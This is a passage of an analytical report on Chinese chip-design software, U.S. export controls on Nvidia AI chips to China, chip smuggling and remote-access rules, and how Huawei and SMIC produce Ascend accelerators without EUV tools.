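Empyrean's tools cover about 80 percent of the steps in designing a digital chip, according to 中财网. Since each step depends on the one before, a customer can't drop the foreign suppliers until tools for the remaining steps are ready. Empyrean is buying companies to fill the gaps. According to Li (2026) in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, these are in verification, place-and-route and logic optimisation. In November 2026, Empyrean also helped fund the merger of two Chinese makers of verification systems.

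Huawei has been working on connecting design tools from different companies. In November 2026 it presented a chain of Chinese tools that it had tested on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The head of Phlexing, one of the suppliers, called it the industry's first successful integration of a Chinese tool chain. This is progress, but his claim also suggests that earlier Chinese tools had not worked together as a complete set.

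Whether Chinese design tools are good enough depends on the node. For mature chips, they are already good enough to take business from Synopsys. Huawei and its partners had developed tools for chips at 14 nm and above by 2023, according to Caixin. Huawei's chips show that a company with enormous engineering resources can manage at 7 nm, but an ordinary Chinese designer might not be able to. For gate-all-around chips, TrendForce judged in 2025 that Chinese tools still fell short.

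Empyrean will find it hard to close that last gap alone, because no Chinese foundry makes 2 nm chips on which Empyrean could test its software, and TSMC certifies its newest design flows with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, as ABI Research notes. Even with perfect tools, a Chinese designer would struggle to get a 2 nm chip made abroad, because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightens the conditions under which foreign foundries can accept such work.

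Huawei hopes to reduce the need for smaller transistors by stacking circuits vertically. This requires new design software, and Empyrean has released a tool for checking stacked chips. Analysts still expect American dominance to be hard to break, according to *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026). In *AI算力需求爆发催生EDA产业整合潮再起* (王, 2026), Chen Wen of the China Semiconductor Industry Association argues that Chinese firms can't copy decades of foreign work at every step and should concentrate on newer fields such as packaging and system simulation. The established companies have less of a head start in these fields, though Synopsys paid $35 billion for Ansys to strengthen its position in simulation.

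### What AI agents change

AI has so far helped the three firms. Their AI tools try hundreds of versions of a design automatically, and every run uses licence capacity. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features can increase this use three- to fivefold per project, and Synopsys has said that contracts with AI tools renew for about 20 percent more. An agent from another company would still have to run the established simulators and checkers, because foundries require their results. (How much agents add to total growth is less clear, and analysts pressed Cadence on that point in October 2026.)

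AI might also help Chinese companies write the tools they lack. Kundojjala and colleagues think no start-up can rebuild an EDA platform from scratch. They cite Mentor Graphics (now Siemens EDA), which was the largest supplier in the late 1980s when it tried to rewrite all its software. The new version arrived years late and full of bugs, and Mentor never regained its lead. Its failure is weaker evidence for their view now that AI agents can write much of the code. But agents can't generate a foundry's measurements or its record of which layouts failed. Chinese companies can get both from SMIC for its existing processes, so AI should help them most with tools for the chips that China already makes.

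Chinese suppliers already report large savings in time and labor. Empyrean says AI agents reduced one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). Lenovo and the Chinese supplier Xpeedic demonstrated a system that reduced manual work by about 90 percent. Xpeedic's latest software also simulates electronics and optics together. These savings are the companies' own results on selected tasks, and Empyrean's chairman has warned against confusing real use with hype.

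Agents could also make a future cut-off take effect faster. *Cadence bets on its own chip design AI models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Synopsys is developing a specialised model with OpenAI that will run on OpenAI's infrastructure, while Cadence lets customers choose where to run its models. A supplier can close an account on a hosted service within minutes, whereas an installed program keeps running until its licence expires. But Chinese designers may never depend on such a service, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, and Empyrean announced in December 2026 that it was developing design agents with a leading Chinese AI company.

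## Nvidia's AI chips and American limits on selling them to China

Most AI companies train and run their models on AI chips that Nvidia designs. Since 2022 the American government has repeatedly changed which of these chips Chinese companies may buy. In January 2026 it began licensing sales of the H200, a powerful older model, but the Chinese government let few of them in, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping them. In December Congress was preparing to write a ban on the newer Blackwell chips into law.

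### Why customers stay with Nvidia

Training a large model takes many accelerators, which constantly exchange results and sit idle until the results they need arrive. Nvidia therefore also sells the equipment that connects them. Its NVLink system joins the 72 accelerators in a Blackwell rack so closely that software can treat them almost as one large chip, and its InfiniBand and Ethernet equipment connects the racks.

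CUDA, the software that Nvidia introduced in 2006, probably does more than the hardware to keep customers. It lets programmers write code for Nvidia's chips in an extended version of the C++ language, and it includes libraries that Nvidia has tuned for each generation of chip. Most AI developers write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls these libraries for them, so in principle the same model can run on another company's chip. But a large developer has also written many of its own routines for Nvidia's hardware. To switch, it has to rewrite them, tune them for speed, and check that training still gives the same results. AI agents can now do much of this work, so CUDA is probably less of a barrier to switching than it was.

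Fishman's figure of more than 85 percent is Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, while Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's supplying much of the rest. Google's chips count for less in sales figures because Google mostly uses them itself or rents them out. AMD sells to the same customers as Nvidia, but it sold just over $5 billion of AI accelerators in 2024, when Nvidia's data-centre business took in about $115 billion. Google's chips are better evidence than AMD's that AI developers can do without CUDA, since Google trains its own leading models on them and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to use up to a million.

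Competition from Google, Amazon and AMD does not help Chinese buyers, because those companies are also American and the export rules apply to any chip above a given performance, whoever designed it.

### How the rules measure a chip

The controls of October 2022 set two thresholds. One was for the speed of a chip's connections to other chips, at 600 gigabytes (GB) a second. The other was for what the rules now call total processing performance (TPP):

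TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed multiplied by its bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers it works with. A chip usually runs about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so its TPP stays roughly the same. If the TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both the TPP threshold of 4,800 and the limit on connection speed. Nvidia's A100 just reached both, with a TPP of 4,992 and connections of 600 GB a second.

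Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing only the connections. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and then the H800, both with connections of 400 GB a second. The H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, so Chinese buyers lost little beyond some efficiency in large training runs.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test, which blocked both chips. It also added a measure of performance density:

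performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Without a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by chip area, buyers could have replaced one large restricted chip with several small ones. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 now came under the controls if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

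Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just inside these limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its area is about 814 mm², so its density is about 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. The H200's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the main threshold.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
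| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.4 TB/s | Restricted since 2023 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s | Barred |

TPP leaves out memory, and Nvidia took advantage of that with the H20. The chip has 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed, so it was poor for training. But it has 83 percent of the H200's memory bandwidth, and it was good for running existing models because bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text. With a 70 GB model, a single user would get at most 57 tokens a second from an H20 and 69 from an H200.

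### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. The requirement applied to any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, and officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion loss on inventory and purchase commitments.

In July the administration changed its mind, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

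### The H200 licences

President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the far more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on January 13, 2026. It allows case-by-case licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s, which covers the H200 and AMD's equivalent but excludes Blackwell. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe the main conditions:

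- **Volume.** Shipments to China can't exceed 50 percent of shipments of the same product to American users.
- **American buyers first.** The seller must certify that the exports won't materially delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them.
- **Users.** The seller must identify the final users, including anyone who will use the chips remotely, and restrict resale.
- **Tariff.** The chips must travel from Taiwan through an American testing laboratory, so that the government can collect a 25 percent import tariff. (The constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour.)

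Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the cap would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, so the licences could have at least tripled China's supply of new high-end accelerators.

By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July it approved three more buyers, among them a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that month that the quantity shipped so far was "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

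Beijing was the main obstacle to these sales. It reportedly warned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and made some approvals conditional on also buying Chinese chips. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, under Chinese import licences granted case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

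Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026. That was about 2.1 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to 黃 (2026), in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*. At $27,000 each, roughly the price press reports gave for Chinese buyers, the sales would equal about 89,000 H200s, less than a tenth of what the cap allowed. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which fits that total.

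Two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At the same price, they would be worth $16 billion, almost seven times the sales Nvidia reported. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these chips as sold, or the sources' figure is too high.

On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping the chips and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Plausible causes include Beijing's import limits and pressure from Washington, where officials and members of Congress were by then questioning how well Nvidia followed the export rules.

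### Smuggling and renting

Chinese companies also get American computing power by importing chips illegally and by renting chips in data centres abroad. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia’s interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance*, distinguishes between the two because American rules have allowed some foreign data centres to serve Chinese customers.

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. If that figure is right, smugglers brought in more chips that year than Nvidia sold under licence in the quarter to October 2026.

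Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of that trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving roughly 6,000 H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. A more recent federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert American AI technology to China. The company has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

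The Megaspeed case has raised doubts about the government's enforcement as well as Nvidia's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four departments and agencies, including his own, had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. In July Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Commerce had added no Chinese company to the list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. The department had reportedly held off listing more than 100 companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

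Nvidia told shareholders in May 2026 that it had no chief compliance officer. Senior managers shared the work, and an existing board committee oversaw it. In November the board set up a separate committee for national security and export controls, and the company's trade compliance staff began reporting directly to Kress.

Renting computing power abroad may give Chinese companies more of it than smuggling chips does. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend $6.8 billion on computing capacity outside China in 2025, more than it planned to spend on chips at home. Renting also lets Chinese companies use Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import.

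The United States moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Citing the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American-owned users.

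In 2024 Dallas described foreign data centres as a way around the controls, and the rule removes much of that option. It will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipments, because officials have to find out who is using a machine as well as where it is. Tang and Tran also warn that tighter limits on renting could lead Chinese customers to return to buying chips, legally or illegally.

### The bills before Congress

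The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on December 8, 2026. Besides the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, the text includes two measures on the chips themselves.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips so officials can check whether the chips are still where the licence allows. The text would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and require the Commerce Department to license remote access, as Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. That would make it harder for a later administration to withdraw the November rule. Neither chamber had voted on the text by December 9.

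The sponsors have a better chance than they did a year earlier, when Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill. Public opinion also favours them. In a December 2026 survey, 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

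Current policy bars direct Blackwell sales to China, so the 18-month ban would mainly stop the president from changing that policy. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would last until at least mid-2028. Blackwell would then be about as old as Nvidia's Hopper generation was when the United States began licensing sales of the H200, a Hopper chip, to China.

### The case for selling

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". In December 2026 he told Congress that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American technology, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). This strategy works only if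 Chinese companies buy the chips, the purchases keep them on CUDA, Chinese chip designers suffer as a result, and the United States can use the dependence later.

Chinese companies want the chips, but Beijing decides whether they may import them, and it let in few in both 2025 and 2026. Tang and Tran expected this in February 2026, when they described H200 imports as a temporary bridge while China built up its own supply. Beijing has good reason to be wary, since the United States cut off the A800 and H800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2025. Khan's 2021 plan to keep China dependent on American chips might have worked better at the time, because Chinese buyers had not yet been through those cut-offs.

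The claim about CUDA is sounder. Engineers who work on H200s write code for Nvidia's software and have less reason to help fix the problems in Huawei's. But the many older Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own also sustain this habit.

Nvidia's sales have also done little to hold back Huawei, which doesn't lack customers: it is short of memory chips and has been raising its prices. Imports of Nvidia chips would have to be much larger before Huawei had trouble selling its own, and Beijing could then restrict those imports again.

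Even if China depended on American chips, the United States could not easily coerce it by threatening to stop sales. Chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working for years after sales stopped, as lithography machines do. China would therefore mainly lose access to newer chips, and the threat would work only if Beijing expected the United States to keep selling those chips if China complied.

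### The case for denial

Senator Jim Banks, who leads the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate, is among those who want to preserve the American lead in AI by keeping the best chips out of China. This can work only if computing power matters a great deal in AI, the controls reduce China's supply by more than Chinese factories can replace, and the lead lasts long enough to be useful.

Chinese companies' efforts to get Nvidia chips, including by illegal means, suggest that computing power matters to them. The controls seem to limit how much they get, even with smuggling and rentals. Licensed sales to China were about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Even if smuggled and rented chips were worth five times as much as those licensed sales, Chinese companies would be using only about 13 percent of what Nvidia sells. China's own factories can't yet make up the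 difference, partly because they lack high-bandwidth memory.

Beijing now limits chip imports, so American sellers would face much the same barrier in China if Washington dropped its export controls. This weakens the usual objection to the controls, which is that they give Chinese chip designers a protected market at home. That drawback was serious when China would otherwise have bought freely from Nvidia. Nvidia's losses from the controls are also small so far. Its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and hardly any of the increase came from licensed sales to China.

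Supporters of denial are vaguer about what the lead is for. Tang and Tran note that American policymakers have never settled whether they aim to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or shape the conditions under which they develop. A cap would need permanent controls that keep up with every new chip. Slowing China down is more realistic, but the delay is valuable only if the United States uses it, for example to improve its defences or negotiate limits on military AI.

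The evidence from 2025 and 2026 favors denying China advanced chips over selling them, mainly because sales were supposed to make China dependent on American chips and Beijing has refused to let that happen. The evidence from the H200 covers only a few months of deliveries, and Beijing might be more willing to accept a better chip. But a better chip would also do more to close the gap in computing power that the controls are meant to preserve.

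### Chatham House's objection to both

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that neither withholding chips nor trading them will give Washington lasting control over Chinese AI. Smuggling undermines enforcement, and developers can improve their models with better algorithms as well as more computing power. Countries also benefit from using AI widely, and smaller models running on ordinary chips are often enough for that.

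The argument about algorithms is the most important, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the main example. It released highly competitive models at a much lower price than its American rivals. But DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the rules of 2022. That is better evidence that the rules were badly drafted than that DeepSeek doesn't need good chips. American companies can also use efficient algorithms, and with more chips they can run more experiments to find them. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so controls can't keep China below that level forever, but having more chips is still an advantage.

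Export controls on the best accelerators will do little to stop a country from automating its offices and factories, because it can do that with models well behind the frontier. The controls are better suited to limiting the few projects that need tens of thousands of chips at once.

Chatham House would keep export controls but add limits on the computing power available for training, controls on who may query advanced models and at what scale, and other layers such as identity checks for cloud customers. It reasons that getting around all of these at once is harder than getting around one or two. The added layers would make American chip controls harder to evade, but the proposal would still depend on those controls. The limits on training and the cloud checks work only where someone can control the chips or the data centres that house them, and controls on queries can't restrict a Chinese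 model that runs on chips in China.

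## How Huawei and SMIC make AI chips under export controls

Huawei designs most of the AI accelerators that China produces for itself, and SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that can make them in quantity. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and SMIC has never had an EUV machine. Huawei should still ship about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, with about 4 percent of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia will ship that year.

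### The cut-off of 2020 and the phone of 2023

Until 2020 TSMC made Huawei's best chips, including a 5 nm phone processor that was among the most advanced in the world. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still supply it until the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips in 2020. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, notes that the August 2020 version of the rule also covered any transaction in controlled items to which Huawei was a party. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Huawei used its stockpiled chips for a while, and its phone business shrank drastically.

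In December 2020 the United States added SMIC to the Entity List too. Officials would refuse export licenses by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, and few machines meet that test. A DUV machine that prints 28 nm chips can also print 7 nm chips with more exposures, so SMIC could keep buying most of what it needed.

In late August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC. Raimondo called the chip "incredibly disturbing". Other American officials doubted that SMIC could make enough of these chips for the market Huawei wanted. SMIC has since made enough for phones, and Huawei now ships tens of millions of them a year. AI chips are several times larger than phone processors, which makes them much harder to produce on the same process.

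### The dies that came from TSMC

TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019. Huawei later moved the design to SMIC as the 910B, and then put two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package to make the 910C. But many of the Ascend chips it sold in 2024 and 2025 contained TSMC dies that Huawei was not allowed to buy.

Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese company that Epoch describes as a shell. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei, and the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. The two figures are compatible, since $500 million buys 50,000 wafers at about $10,000 each. Getting 2.9 million dies from those wafers would mean 58 working dies per wafer out of about 80, a plausible yield for a process TSMC had run for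 years.

That was enough to supply every Ascend sold in those two years. Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the 2024 chips had one die, Huawei needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the dies failed in packaging. So the sales figures alone can't show that SMIC made any Ascend dies. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, raises the possibility that it made few or none. Patel and colleagues think SMIC was making them in volume by 2025 and that Huawei lacked the memory to finish the chips.

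A September 2025 forecast was that Huawei's TSMC dies would run out within nine months. If it was right, the second half of 2026 is the first test of whether SMIC alone can supply the dies for Huawei's accelerators.

### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

The tightest metal lines in a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart, and a single immersion DUV exposure can only manage about 76 nm. SMIC therefore has to use multipatterning, which typically works like this:

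1. Print lines 80 nm apart in a temporary material.
2. Coat them with a thin film, then etch straight down until the film remains only on the sides of each line.
3. Remove the original lines. Each one leaves behind two strips of film, called spacers, so the spacers are 40 nm apart.
4. Cut the pattern wherever a wire should end. The cuts are too close together for one exposure, so this might take three.
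5. Etch the finished pattern into the chip.

The layer takes four exposures instead of one. To make lines 30 nm apart, the chipmaker would print lines 120 nm apart and make spacers twice, halving the distance to 60 nm and then to 30 nm. The spacers need no alignment because the thickness of the film determines their position, but each cut has to be within a few nanometres of its intended position.

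Suppose a chip has ten such layers, which take 10 exposure cycles with EUV and 40 with DUV. Suppose also that the extra work makes a DUV wafer 30 percent more expensive. The table shows how small losses in each cycle add up. These numbers are illustrative because SMIC doesn't publish its figures.

| Chips lost in each cycle | Yield with EUV | Yield with DUV | Cost of a working DUV chip |
|---|---|---|---|
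| 0.5% | 95% | 82% | 1.5 times the EUV chip |
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 1.8 times |
| 2% | 82% | 45% | 2.4 times |

The penalty grows quickly as the process gets worse, so it is largest for a foundry new to multipatterning. Each extra exposure also takes machine time, so a factory with a fixed number of DUV machines finishes fewer wafers.

Production is also slower. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished processor, compared with about three for similar TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. Engineers who must wait eight months for results before trying the next improvement can try three in two years, instead of the eight they could try with a three-month wait.

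### Smaller dies for a weaker process

Huawei seems to have designed its 2026 accelerator, the Ascend 950, around SMIC's limits. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield.

Epoch assumes, as an example, that 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work. By the defect formula, that implies 0.26 defects per cm². At that density, 18 percent of 665 mm² dies would work, or about 14 per wafer, compared with 35 percent of 400 mm² dies, or about 50 per wafer. Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer with the smaller dies.

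SMIC keeps its actual yield secret. Patel and colleagues call it poor without giving a number. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's AI chips worked, up from 20 percent a year earlier. For dies of 665 mm², a 40 percent yield implies about 0.14 defects per cm², half of what Epoch's example assumes, though spare circuits in the design could explain some of the difference.

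Smaller dies make for a slower chip. The 950DT, the version with fast memory, does 8-bit arithmetic half as fast as Nvidia's H100 of 2022 and about a third slower than the 910C's rating would suggest. McGuire thinks this drop in speed may be a sign that SMIC is struggling. It could also be a sensible trade-off, since Huawei needs many adequate chips more than a few excellent ones, and it used some of the 950's area to make the chip easier to program.

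Huawei's 950 is almost seven times slower than Nvidia's B300 at 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, while the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chips also perform below their rated speeds in use. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C delivered 60 percent of an H100's performance. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

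SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20 percent. Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with each of the next two generations, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Huawei partly makes up for slow chips by linking hundreds of them in one system, CloudMatrix.

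Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two layers of circuitry, which it calls LogicFolding. It reports that partial stacking raised the density of its 2026 phone processor by 54 percent. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines this requires, so the plan is realistic in that respect. But an accelerator gives off far more heat than a phone chip, and a stack of two large dies fails if either die is defective. Huawei doesn't expect a stacked Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack chips made on a much denser process.

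### How many Ascends

| Estimate by | Units in 2025 | Units in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 (all Chinese AI chips) | – | Not published |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | Top of the range of published estimates |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | Middle case doubled |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | – | Model of die and memory supply |
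| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Adds up what each source of memory could support |

McGuire meant the high case to exceed what Huawei could plausibly make, but its 2025 figure matches what Epoch, and Patel and colleagues, estimate Huawei made. The Commerce Department's figure now looks much too low, unless it left out chips with TSMC dies.

Huawei reportedly told the Wall Street Journal's sources to expect 1.5 million units in 2026, which is similar to Epoch's forecast. It also expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Together, these forecasts imply $8,000 a chip, well below Epoch's assumed price for the 950DT. But the revenue forecast was based on existing orders for the cheaper 950PR, so it may leave out later sales.

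SMIC should have room to make the roughly 1.07 million 950s that Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call the estimate conservative. At 50 working dies per wafer, and with a fifth lost in packaging, Huawei would need about 4,400 wafers a month, or 7 percent of SMIC's 2026 capacity. If each wafer yielded only a third as many working dies, the share would be 22 percent.

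Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, nevertheless describe SMIC's 7 nm capacity as the more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia. Both views could be right, because Huawei's phone processors also need SMIC's 7 nm lines, and Huawei's smaller rivals have to compete for what remains. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. That figure includes older processes, so it doesn't show how full the 7 nm lines are. Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), and moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters. An earlier launch won't add much computing power if Huawei can't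 make the chips in volume.

### China's new computing power against Nvidia's

Epoch AI converts each company's output into H100-equivalents by dividing the combined rated speed of its chips by the rated speed of one H100. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty.

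China's total supply of AI computing power is somewhat larger than Huawei's output. Epoch assumes that Huawei produces about 80 percent of the domestic supply, so the total for all Chinese designers would be 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Licensed H200s add roughly 100,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that smugglers brought in 312,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. If they brought in as many in 2026, China would gain about 1.5 million in all, or 6 to 7 percent of Nvidia's output.

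China does better if older chips and rented ones count too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with 20 million that the leading chip designers have produced worldwide. That is about 14 percent:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
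| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

The numbers for renting and smuggling are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 chips smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. But even if these estimates are far off, about two-thirds of the total comes from foreign companies' chips, and many of the Chinese companies' chips contain TSMC dies. If China's share of new computing power stays at 6 or 7 percent, its share of the world total will fall unless it can rent much more abroad.

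### Have the controls made China more self-reliant?

Steinfeld argues that export controls work against their own purpose because they give Chinese companies a reason to build what they used to import. The Chinese government had long wanted a domestic chip industry, but companies preferred foreign products because they were better. In 2018 an American ban nearly bankrupted the telecoms company ZTE within months. After that and the bans on Huawei and SMIC, companies wanted a domestic chip industry too. Huawei now buys from Chinese suppliers that could not have competed with American ones, and its orders pay for them to improve.

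Chinese phone makers offer a good test of this argument because they have the same government but face different American rules. Xiaomi is still allowed to use TSMC, which made a 3 nm processor for it in 2025. The controls bar Huawei from using TSMC, which led it to turn to SMIC and begin building its own factories.

The export controls also coincided with heavy investment. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, the toolmaker Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion. But many of the machines Huawei bought were foreign, and it took some of them apart to copy. Its spending is therefore better evidence of how much it wants to be self-reliant than of how far it has got.

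Sales by Chinese toolmakers are more direct evidence, but they are mixed. Naura, the largest, reported that its revenue roughly tripled from 9.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 29.8 billion in 2024, but it had also almost tripled in the previous three years. Growth did speed up at AMEC, which specialises in etching machines. Its revenue grew by a factor of 1.9 from 2018 to 2021 and 2.9 from 2021 to 2024. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because China was building so many factories.

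The shift is larger in AI chips. Nvidia supplied 90 percent of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's Eric Xu now says that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). US controls are only part of the cause, since Beijing has also kept Nvidia's chips out.

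### The case that the gap matters more

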